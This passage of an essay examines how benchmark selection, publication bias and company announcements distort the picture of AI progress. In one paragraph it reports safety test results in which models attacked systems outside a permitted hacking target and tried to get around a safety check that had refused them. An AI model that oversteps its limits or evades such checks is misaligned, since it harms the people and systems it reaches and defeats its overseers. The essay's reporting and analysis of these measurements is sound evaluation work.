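All of these examples are well known, which makes them a biased sample. When scores on a benchmark rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in half a year, it gets attention, and people remember that it started near zero. If scores stay at zero, researchers have no new result to report and may stop running the benchmark. After a few years, it would be missing from any list of famous cases, including this one.

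Of the benchmarks discussed here, ZeroBench comes closest to one that started near zero and was then forgotten. The *Benchmark Health Index* found that few others used it, and in September 2025 ZeroBench's project page still showed only the launch scores. Neither fact proves neglect, since others may have tested newer models and published the results elsewhere.

ARC-AGI-1 is an example of how much support a benchmark can need while scores rise slowly. The winning program in the 2020 competition scored 20%, and the best score was still only about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Over the same period, Chollet and colleagues record, the prize money rose from $20,000 to $1.1 million. Late in 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 88%. Without the prizes and a foundation devoted to the test, fewer people might have been running it by then.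 A group of nurses and programmers with one grant for Rota-100 could not wait five years for scores to rise.

Burnham told Epoch AI that it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero", and that builders now have to be cleverer to find something models can't do. This counts against the idea that such tests were ever hard to come by. But he also said that there was only so much to learn from benchmarks when models were less capable. If scores of zero were that easy to get and that uninformative, builders had good reason to leave most of these tests unpublished, and we could infer little from the few published ones about how many were built.

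A researcher could test this by taking every benchmark published in one year, say 2022, on which the best model scored below 5%, and tracing each to the present, with most attention to those that have no later scores. If scores on most of them rose quickly, starting near zero would be a normal early stage for a benchmark. If most of them disappeared, the famous benchmarks that started near zero and then rose would be exceptions. The study would need only existing papers, but it would miss tests that builders dropped before publication.

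## Which low scores are published, and which are left out?

A benchmark that somebody drafts and then abandons leaves no trace, and scientists have the same problem with experiments. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, described the extreme case, in which researchers look for effects that don't exist. About 5% of their studies still pass the usual significance test by chance, and journals publish only those. The journals fill up with false findings, while the other 95% of the studies sit in file drawers.

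Usually nobody knows what unpublished studies found. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) examines an exception, a US programme called TESS that pays for survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and keeps an archive of them. Reviewers approve each proposal before the experiment runs, and TESS requires enough participants to detect an effect, so a null result can't simply be put down to a poor design or a small sample. Franco and colleagues searched for papers from the 249 studies dated 2002 to 2012, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies that they couldn't trace. They could use 221 of the 249.

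About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results, where most or all of the hypotheses failed. Almost all of this gap arose because researchers chose not to write up 65% of the null results, compared with about 5% of the strong ones. Once written up, the two kinds of results were published at similar rates, about 57% for null results and 63% for strong ones.

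Franco and colleagues also received detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen thought that such a paper had no chance of publication, and nine had turned to other projects. Two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

A group that runs 140 draft ward months and sees every run fail is in a similar position. It may expect reviewers to reject the paper, or it may lose interest. But benchmarks have no equivalent of TESS, so nobody knows whether builders abandon 65% of such drafts or 5%.

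The file-drawer analogy is weaker for finished benchmarks. A null result usually disappoints the researcher who gets it, but ZeroBench and ProgramBench present models' zero scores as their main finding. Those scores disappoint the companies whose models got them, so the analogy fits company announcements better than research papers. Even then, leaving a low score out of an announcement doesn't keep it secret, because anyone with access to the model and a public benchmark can run the test.

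### What companies highlighted in 2025

Baack and colleagues provide the most detailed record of model announcements. They used a public ranking of chatbots and Stanford's list of notable models to choose 11 developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and four Chinese companies. They read the main announcement of each of the 139 models that these developers released in 2025 and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. For 27 models, the announcement mentioned no benchmarks. For the analysis, they counted different sizes of the same model as one release.

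Of the 231 benchmarks found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%.

These figures could result from developers avoiding unflattering comparisons, or from differences between their products, since the collection includes models that generate images, audio and video as well as text. In 36 cases, ten of them OpenAI's, a developer also highlighted a benchmark that it had wholly or partly created. A rival may have no interest in promoting OpenAI's test, even if its own model does well on it.

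Baack and colleagues analysed which benchmarks appeared, but not the models' scores, and they had no list of tests that companies ran and left out. Their study therefore shows selective highlighting, but not that low scores caused the omissions. Their finding that Humanity's Last Exam was the ninth most popular benchmark of the year is some evidence against this explanation, because the best model had scored only 8.0% on it at launch.

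They also excluded model cards, the technical documents that companies publish alongside their models. This was sensible because they wanted to study what companies advertise to the public. But a benchmark missing from an announcement may still be in the model card, so the 63.2% figure probably overstates how rarely developers report on the same tests.

### When ARC-AGI-2 entered the tables

To find out whether companies omit scores because they are low, we need cases in which someone else measured the omitted score. ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles released in March 2025, provides one.

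OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The text of *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) mentions no ARC-AGI result, and the long tables in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) don't include one. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page of collected results, gives the model's score as 10%. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, and Google DeepMind's published table included ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI also included the test in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) that December.

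| New model | Release | ARC-AGI-2 in the company's table? | Its score | A competitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | 10% | Grok 4: 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Yes | 31.1% | GPT-5.1: 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Yes | 52.9% | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.1% |

Google's November table and OpenAI's December table may not be the first in which each company listed ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Going by these two tables, Google listed the benchmark when it was about eight months old, and OpenAI when it was about nine months old. By then, both companies had scores far above 3.0%, which no system had exceeded as of May.

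In *GPT-5 hot take*, his first reaction to the August launch, Gary Marcus wrote that OpenAI had "conveniently" forgotten to include ARC-AGI-2 in its livestream. Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, pointed out that Grok 4 had done better on it. GPT-5 scored 10%, twice the score of OpenAI's o3-pro. This suggests that OpenAI left out the result because it trailed a competitor's, not because it was near zero.

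OpenAI's tables also left out the older ARC-AGI-1. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 scored 66% on it and Grok 4 scored 67%. Since 66% is not an embarrassingly low score, the two omissions fit a reluctance to show GPT-5 behind Grok 4 better than a reluctance to show low scores. They also fit a lack of interest in the ARC-AGI tests, at least until December, when OpenAI listed both.

OpenAI was much quicker to report a test on which GPT-5 excelled. The company Sierra published the telecom section of τ²-bench, in which a model has to help a simulated customer who can also take actions, two months before GPT-5's launch. No model in Sierra's paper scored above 49%. GPT-5 scored 97%, and OpenAI put the result near the top of its page for developers. ARC-AGI-2 had been available for longer, so OpenAI can't have left it out merely because it was new.

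Still, companies do publish some results that show them behind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the new model scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. It also ranks Astra below three Claude models on a general index of AI ability.

### Low scores that companies do print

Companies seem more willing to publish a very low score when it belongs to an older model. In Google's chart for Gemini 3 Pro, reproduced by VentureBeat, the new model scored 23.4% on a mathematics test called MathArena Apex, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.5%. OpenAI reports 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra on a test built from recent software vulnerabilities, beside 5.5% for its predecessor. In both cases the low score shows how much the new model has improved. The companies may not have run these tests when the older models came out, so neither case proves that they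 concealed the earlier scores.

Companies sometimes publish low scores for their new models as well. OpenAI included GPT-5.2's 14.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in a short table at the top of its announcement. The improvement was also small, since GPT-5.1 had scored 12.5%. This would be hard to explain if companies hid every low score, though 14.6% is not close to zero.

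The same announcement led with GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work, on which human judges rated GPT-5.2's work as good as a professional's or better in 70.9% of comparisons. It did not include the Remote Labor Index, another test of professional work, which had come out in October and on which GPT-5.2 later succeeded at only about 2.5% of projects. Readers would have had a very different impression of automated office work if the announcement had included both figures. But OpenAI may not have known the second one, since the benchmark was only weeks old and its human judging is slow.

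A company can also choose between scores on the same test. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI listed only the 99.9% from the harness with its own memory features, with a footnote saying it had changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". That may fairly describe what customers would get, but Astra's table does not show that the score in ARC Prize's Standard harness was 37 points lower. A reader who looked only for missing benchmarks would not have found this kind of selection.

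### What a missing row can tell us

ZeroBench appears in none of OpenAI's tables for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, although all three launches included tests of vision. ProgramBench, published in May 2026, is also missing from the Astra tables, which list six coding results. These omissions don't establish that the models did badly, because the tables would look the same if Astra had rebuilt half of the programs in ProgramBench or if OpenAI had never tried it.

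A calculation with invented numbers shows how little we learn from the silence. Suppose a company leaves out 95% of the tests on which its model does badly and 80% of those on which it does well. Before seeing the announcement, we think that a bad result and a good one are equally likely. After finding no result, the probability of a bad one is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

The company in this example is strongly biased, because it publishes good results four times as often as bad ones. Yet a missing score raises the probability that the result was bad only from 50% to 54%, since most tests are missing from any announcement whatever the score. That rate of omission is realistic, as even the tenth most frequent benchmark in the data from Baack and colleagues is missing from three-quarters of the announcements.

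Silence tells us more when a company reported a test for its last model and then dropped it. Suppose the company drops 60% of such tests after a bad result and 10% after a good one. The same calculation gives

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86%

A missing test suggests a low score only if companies seldom drop tests for other reasons, and the known cases make that doubtful. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 62.6% on the airline section of τ²-bench, slightly below the older o3. In December, OpenAI left out the airline section and said that the reference answers used for grading were of lower quality. That explanation is convenient, because GPT-5 had not improved on o3 in that section, but OpenAI had already published the poor result, and the explanation may be true. Anyone could check it by going through the airline answers by hand.

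*State of Benchmarks*, a personal blog post by Chen, gives another example. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 reported a score of 80.0% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Chen says that a week later, the announcement of GPT-5.2-Codex, a version made for coding, left the test out. Chen asks whether the new version had scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5, which had reached 80.9%. Chen also argues that differences this small are mostly noise, which would be a good reason to drop the test. In either case, the missing score was probably far above zero.

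A larger comparison would provide the best evidence. For each launch, a researcher could collect the scores that independent testers published within a month, then record how high each score was, whether the model led its competitors and whether the company listed the test. If companies left out low scores more often than high ones even when their model was ahead, that would support the claim about near-zero scores. If they left out only scores that trailed competitors, competition would explain the omissions. The omission of GPT-5's 66% on ARC-AGI-1 fits that explanation. Anthropic's and Meta's tables would be a good place to look for more cases.

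### Ordinary reasons and commercial ones

Companies have ordinary reasons to leave tests out, and the simplest is lack of space. The table at the top of GPT-5.2's announcement has ten rows, while the appendix has about 40. Lack of space can explain why a score is missing from the first table, but an online appendix has room for one more row.

Relevance to customers is a better reason. OpenAI built GPT-5's announcement around three of the most common uses of ChatGPT: writing, coding and health. Somebody who wants help with a cover letter doesn't need to know how well the model solves the coloured grids in ARC-AGI-2. But OpenAI listed ARC-AGI-2 in December, when customers had no obvious new reason to care about it. By then, OpenAI's score had risen above 50% and Google had decided to advertise its own score. These changes make a commercial explanation more likely for ARC-AGI-2, though they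 don't prove it.

Developers leave out some tests, or parts of them, because they are doubtful or won't run. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because their solutions didn't reliably pass on its own computers, and it listed them. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the other 477. Its score on all 500 would have been 71.5% if it had failed the 23 and 76.1% if it had passed them. Readers can therefore work out how much the omission could change the score, which they can't do when a whole benchmark is missing.

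Doubts about a test don't always lead companies to drop it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam came after that report. July was about halfway through the period, so this doesn't show that companies became keener on the exam, but they clearly didn't abandon it. A company that calls a test too flawed to report may be right, but readers can fairly ask whether it applies the same standard to the tests it does well on.

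Cost matters too, as Chen notes, because evaluations have become more expensive to run. A company will naturally spend its testing budget first on tests that its customers ask about or that its competitors have reported. If it expects its model to score zero on Rota-100, it may never run the test. Fewer zeros would then be published, even though nobody had hidden a result.

### When zero is good news

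The incentive to leave out low scores reverses when a test measures a dangerous ability. A company that wants to release a model would like to report that the model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm, but it took extra precautions. A score near zero on a test of that ability would have been the most reassuring result, and OpenAI would have had good reason to publish it.

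None of the 231 benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data deals with safety, which they say companies usually leave to model cards (also called system cards). These can contain tests that the company made hard on purpose. In the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI explains that it built one set of safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. This is close to adversarial filtering, except that the company is choosing cases that are hard for its own models.

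Announcements now also include results near zero. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's safety results in a separate table. One test gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task to see whether they would attack something outside the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. Another measured how often a model tried to get around a safety check that had refused it permission. Sol's rate was 0.29% and Astra's was 0.00%. A third measured harmful behaviour while using a computer, where the rate fell from 22.0% to 2.4%.

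Unlike a test of weapons knowledge, which measures what a model is able to do, these tests measure what it does when it has the chance. The company wants a low number in both cases, and a score of zero can still be luck if the test is small. The fall from 48.2% to 0.0% is too large to be luck unless the test was tiny, but the fall from 0.29% to 0.00% is weaker evidence. If 0.29% represents a single case, Sol had about 345 attempts. A model with the same tendency would show no cases in 345 attempts about 37% of the time, so Astra might be no better than Sol on this test. The improvement would be convincing over several thousand attempts, but the table doesn't say how many there were.

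Hacking ability is an awkward case because customers want some of it. In the opening paragraph of its Astra announcement, OpenAI reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also says in the announcement that Astra has reached the "Critical" level in the company's own scheme for dangerous abilities. It argues that people who defend computer systems can use the same skill to find and fix flaws. A company that sells to these defenders has a reason to advertise a high score, even though a low one would be more reassuring.

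A reassuring zero on a test of dangerous skills may also come from a broken test, but companies have less reason to check. A company that scores 0 on Rota-100 will want to know whether the calendar tool crashed, because fixing it might raise the score. If a crash makes a model look unable to help with a weapon, finding the fault could delay the release.

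## How does the selection distort the picture of AI progress?

Estimates of how fast AI is improving have to rely on comparable test scores. If AI is improving more slowly at the skills without such scores, its overall progress will seem faster than it is.

### Ten invented skills

Suppose there are only ten skills, and we measure each by its log-odds of success:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the best model's chance of success. A chance of 50% gives 0, 5% gives −2.9 and 95% gives 2.9. Unlike a percentage, this measure has no minimum or maximum, so a skill can keep improving by equal steps however low or high it starts.

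Five of the skills start at 5% and improve by 2 units a year. The other five start at 0.25%, or about −6 units, and improve by 0.2 units a year. A researcher charts only the skills with scores between 5% and 95%, because models are hard to tell apart outside that range. The fast skills reach 95% after about three years, but by then someone has written harder tests for them, so they stay on the chart.

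The chart shows an average improvement of 2 units a year. The true average is

(5 × 2 + 5 × 0.2) / 10 = 1.1

The slow skills need about 3 more units to reach 5%, which takes about 15 years. When they join the chart, its average rate of improvement drops from 2 to 1.1 units a year. AI then seems to have slowed down, although every skill is improving at the same rate as before.

The chart is even more misleading about when AI will be good at everything. The slow skills have to gain about 8.9 units to reach 95%. That would take four and a half years at the charted speed and about eight years at the true average speed, but it will take 45 years at the speed those skills are actually improving.

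All of this assumes that the lowest-scoring skills also improve most slowly. If all ten skills improved by 2 units a year, the chart would show the right speed, and the missing five would appear on it after about 18 months. Low scores and slow improvement may well go together, since a skill that has improved slowly for years will tend to have a low score today. But a score can also be low because developers haven't worked on the skill yet, and it may rise quickly once they do.

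### Time horizons outside software

The best evidence on this comes from METR, which compared time horizons across several kinds of work in July 2025. METR had already found that the horizon on software and research tasks was doubling about every seven months. To see whether other work followed a similar trend, its researchers chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long the tasks take people.

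They used a formula much like the one in item response theory, with human working time in place of difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. METR also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

Many benchmarks publish only one overall score for each model, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon h and β. For these, METR assumed that β was about 0.6, its average on METR's own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. With that β, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If every task on a benchmark took people two minutes and a model passed 20% of them, its estimated horizon would be about 24 seconds.

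The method can't estimate a horizon from a score of zero, because any horizon above zero predicts that a model will sometimes succeed. A benchmark on which every model scored zero would have shown no trend, so METR could not have included it in the comparison.

On science questions, mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, two benchmarks of computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with about one doubling every 20 months. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

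Growth rates can still differ greatly between benchmarks. The horizon doubled fastest on a set of competition mathematics problems, about every three months. If the rates for mathematics and driving both continued for five years, the mathematics horizon would grow about a million-fold and the driving horizon eight-fold.

The driving figure is also the least like the others because it comes from records of how far drivers travelled before they had to take over, and drivers may have used the system mainly where they expected it to work. METR thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The slow rate may therefore reflect Tesla's product more than AI's ability to drive.

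Some of the task lengths are also rough estimates. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa based his estimates on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR calls each benchmark's result "fairly noisy" and puts more weight on the overall pattern.

METR gave no trend in time horizons for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this would not mean that the model could do two days of skilled work. A person can skip through a long video to find the answer, and a question about an hour-long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a one-minute video.

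METR suspects that benchmarks are "selected for domains that are likely to see progress", so its own comparison may cover mostly domains where AI improves quickly. METR then had to select again, choosing from the benchmarks on which people had tested many models.

Computer use was the only domain with short horizons in METR's main comparison, so METR says it can't tell whether such domains tend to catch up or stagnate. It adds that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks in the comparison barely test the main skills of either. Rota-100 would test a little of the skills used in each.

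METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated with new results in May 2026, still refers readers to this comparison when it discusses other domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days. But METR's tasks are still mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The May update warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so METR was running short of hard enough tasks in the fields it measures best. Meanwhile, the main skills of nursing and management still had almost no measurements.

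### Is only the level wrong, or the trend as well?

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Anson Ho (2025) asked why AI had automated so few ten-minute tasks if it could already do hour-long ones. Part of his answer was that time horizons depend heavily on the kind of work. He considered METR's doubling time more informative than the horizon at any given moment. In a comment on the essay, Kwa predicted that benchmarks closer to real economic output would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates". Another commenter expected slower improvement.

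If Kwa is right, benchmark selection makes AI look more capable than it is but gives roughly the right trend. Skills with low scores would be a fixed amount of time behind the others. A horizon that is 50 times shorter is about 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at one doubling every four months. METR's comparison put computer use about two years behind.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, contains more evidence for this view. It examines whether messy tasks show a different trend. It lists 16 features that make real work harder than a tidy test, such as a limited resource, real-time coordination or mistakes that can't be undone. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

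Models did worse on messier tasks. Each extra messy feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of the tasks.

However, none of the tasks was very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and the highest was no more than 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If their line relating messiness to success continued to a score of 12, the success rate there would be about 71 percentage points lower than on an average task of the same length. Most models' success rates on average tasks were already below 71%, so the line would have to flatten out, perhaps with success rates near zero. The evidence for a shared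 trend therefore comes from tasks that models could already sometimes do. Nearly all of them were also software and research tasks with automatic scoring.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether other skills improve as fast as software skills. Kwa and colleagues start from the horizon of OpenAI's o1, which was 39 minutes, and assume it doubles every 218 days. At that rate, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. If the true starting horizon were half as long, AI would reach that point only 0.6 years later, and even a horizon 50 times shorter would add only about 3.4 years. If the horizon took twice as long to double, the delay would be 4.8 years. A forecaster who badly misjudged how capable AI is today could therefore still be more accurate than one who applied the software trend to a skill that improves at half the speed.

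Games provide evidence against a shared trend. Ho repeats Tamay Besiroglu's point that if researchers had measured time horizons in chess, they would have credited AI systems of the early 1990s with horizons of hours or days, though this relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to working time. Progress in chess was real, but it was a poor guide to when computers would write an essay or fix a bug. Even closely related games followed different timetables. METR notes that a superhuman chess program arrived in 1997, while Go took until 2016 and poker until 2017 to 2019.

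Self-driving is the only case in METR's comparison that clearly departs from the common trend, and its data are weak. Computer use clearly follows the trend at a much lower level, but it may not be a good model for other missing skills. OSWorld found that more than 75% of the failures it examined involved clicking in the wrong place, often after a sensible plan. Developers can work directly on a problem like that, though it might not explain the low scores on WebArena, where models can read a web page's structure instead of looking at a picture of it. Nobody has measured whether models fail at running a hospital ward, so no similar fault has been identified there.

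Even if most of the missing skills follow the common trend, a few slow ones could determine when AI can do a whole job. For example, a model that can schedule staff for every shift on a hospital ward still can't replace the ward manager if it can't calm an angry relative. METR says the date of full automation will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated, so it considers identifying the hardest ones especially important.

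So far, the evidence for a common trend is reasonable for tasks that a model can do on a screen and a program can check, but very weak for other tasks. A commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Adam Scholl's essay on benchmark bias, gives a fair summary of METR's comparison. He considers it a small reason to expect doubling times of less than ten months in many domains, but almost no evidence about current ability at the tasks that matter most to him.

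### Which tasks do researchers find interesting?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a similar selection effect in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts but struggled to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. People now often use it as a general rule that what is hard for humans is easy for AI, and vice versa.

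Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the rule on a fair sample of tasks. He divides tasks by how hard they are for people and for AI, and argues that researchers ignore two of the four groups because they find them uninteresting:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe (little attention) | Playing football (much attention) |
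| Hard for people | Searching the web (much attention) | Predicting share prices, picking hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts (little attention) |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like judging brightness without drawing attention to them. Serious researchers mostly avoid trying to predict share prices because they see little prospect of progress. Football interests researchers because people can play it and AI can't yet play it well, and web search interests them because it helps people so much.

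Suppose each of the four groups contains 25 tasks. Across all 100, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for AI. But among the 50 that get attention, every task that is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. The paradox then looks like a law, although it comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

Narayanan doesn't count tasks either, so his table only suggests how the pattern could arise, and the paradox may still be partly true. His argument supports only part of the suspicion about benchmarks. Researchers pay a lot of attention to tasks that people find easy and AI does badly, and the ARC-AGI puzzles belong to that group. The tasks they neglect because AI fails at them are mostly tasks that people fail at too. Running a ward doesn't fit neatly into any of the four groups, because many people can do it after years of practice and nobody knows how well AI would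 do.

He also gives a reason not to assume that slow skills will stay slow. Computer vision used to be a standard example of something hard for machines. Around 2012, deep learning suddenly improved object recognition, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. They had lacked fast enough hardware and, until shortly before 2012, the idea of using graphics chips. Anyone who had extrapolated from progress in vision up to 2010 would have been much too pessimistic. In the ten-skill example, one such breakthrough could bring a slow skill onto the chart in two years instead of 15.

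Good results on narrow tests have often failed to carry over to ordinary use. Narayanan cites IBM's Watson, which did well in narrow demonstrations but failed in real settings that could differ from what it was trained for. Anyone who judged Watson by the demonstrations would have been too optimistic.

### When selection makes AI look worse

Some selection works in the opposite direction. Adversarial filtering makes AI look too weak when a benchmark comes out and can then make progress look too fast.

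Viral failures can mislead much as a company's announcement can, except that people choose the bad results. Suppose a model answers a simple kind of question correctly 99% of the time, and a million people each try it once. About 10,000 of them will see a wrong answer, and the most absurd of those may reach millions of readers. Few people share the 990,000 correct answers. The failure is real, but readers can't tell from its popularity how often the model makes it.

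The failures that people meet in their own work are better evidence. In Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic model of AI's uneven reliability, a bridge stands for the tasks a user might face. The bridge has short, safe spans of 2 metres and long, dangerous ones of 8 metres, in equal numbers. The average span is 5 metres. But somebody crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average that person experiences is

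0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

In the same way, users can run into a model's weak spots more often than an average over its strong and weak areas would suggest. If developers double the number of supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance the user travels. The system can improve at the same rate everywhere and stay just as uneven. This theoretical model doesn't show how large the effect is in practice, but it does show that users can keep complaining about failures while benchmark scores rise.

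Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

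As one reader of the report pointed out, the new result is less dramatic than it looks. The hard section had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved by any model from three to at most eight, or to five by the reader's count. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck could have helped but probably doesn't explain the whole result. Even so, the experts were wrong about the best score, which is what they had been asked about.

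These mistakes are good evidence that experts can underestimate progress on an existing benchmark, but weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because the people who write forecasting questions also select benchmarks. They need benchmarks with regular results and have little reason to ask about a test if nobody expects its scores to change. If forecasters predicted 5% on such a test and the score stayed at zero, they would have overestimated progress, but few surveys would record the mistake.

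One forecaster's record shows that the error can go in either direction. In December 2024, the forecaster, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, made predictions for the end of 2025 that were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the same blog, explains that the forecaster made new predictions in January 2026 and within weeks found those for software engineering "much too conservative". Software is the best-measured field, so forecasts can be wrong even where benchmarks are plentiful.

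### Level, speed and breadth

Selection can make AI look more or less capable than it is. Filtered exams make it look less capable, while tasks with clear goals and automatic checks probably make it look more capable. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead.

Even within software, the measured level of AI ability depends on which tasks and which people a researcher chooses. Kwa and colleagues gave models some of METR's own programming jobs. One of them, adding simple comments to ten files, took the code's maintainers less than five minutes, and models failed it in all 30 attempts. A contractor new to the code needed about an hour and a half. The failures are surprising if the task is rated by the maintainers' time, which makes it very easy, but much less surprising if it is rated by the contractor's time, which makes it fairly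 long.

Selection is more likely to overstate the speed of AI progress than to understate it. Builders prefer domains where they expect progress, developers train models on tasks they can measure, and researchers can calculate a rate only when scores change. Progress is therefore likely to be faster on tested skills than on untested ones, though nobody knows how much faster. Estimates vary even for software. The horizon of models from 2024 doubled about every 143 days on METR's tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the difference may arise because SWE-bench annotators seem to have underestimated how long the easy tasks take. A doubling time of a few months is reasonable for programming, but there is no good basis for applying it to nursing.

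The breadth of AI's skills is the hardest to judge from existing scores, because a higher score on a familiar skill doesn't show that AI has gained a new one. In the ten-skill example, the number of skills on which the best model succeeds at least half the time rises from zero to five within 18 months, then stays at five until year 30. During that plateau, the researcher's chart can still show rapid progress on successively harder tests.

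A count of skills above some level of success would show that AI had gained no new ones, but only if somebody had tested all ten skills. The 43 real benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined had no examples from ten of the 23 job families, so a count based on them could not show whether AI had gained the skills those jobs need.

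## How can a skill be measured before any model has it?

To count the skills AI has gained, researchers need a list of skills chosen without considering AI's abilities, and a test for each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing both. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities.

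### Abilities taken from psychology

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists worked out from over a century of test results. Each of the ten broad abilities on the list contributes up to 10 points to a total score of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
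| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 earned at least half the points on two abilities, and GPT-5 did so on five. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained, 17 came from abilities on which GPT-4 had scored zero. A researcher who had left out those abilities because GPT-4 failed them would have missed more than half of the progress. However, ten of the 17 points are for vision and hearing, and the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored couldn't process images or sound.

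GPT-5's remaining zero is for storing new information in long-term memory. In one sample task, the model must recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation, and in another it must format a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website gives scores only for these two models, so the zero may not apply to newer models.

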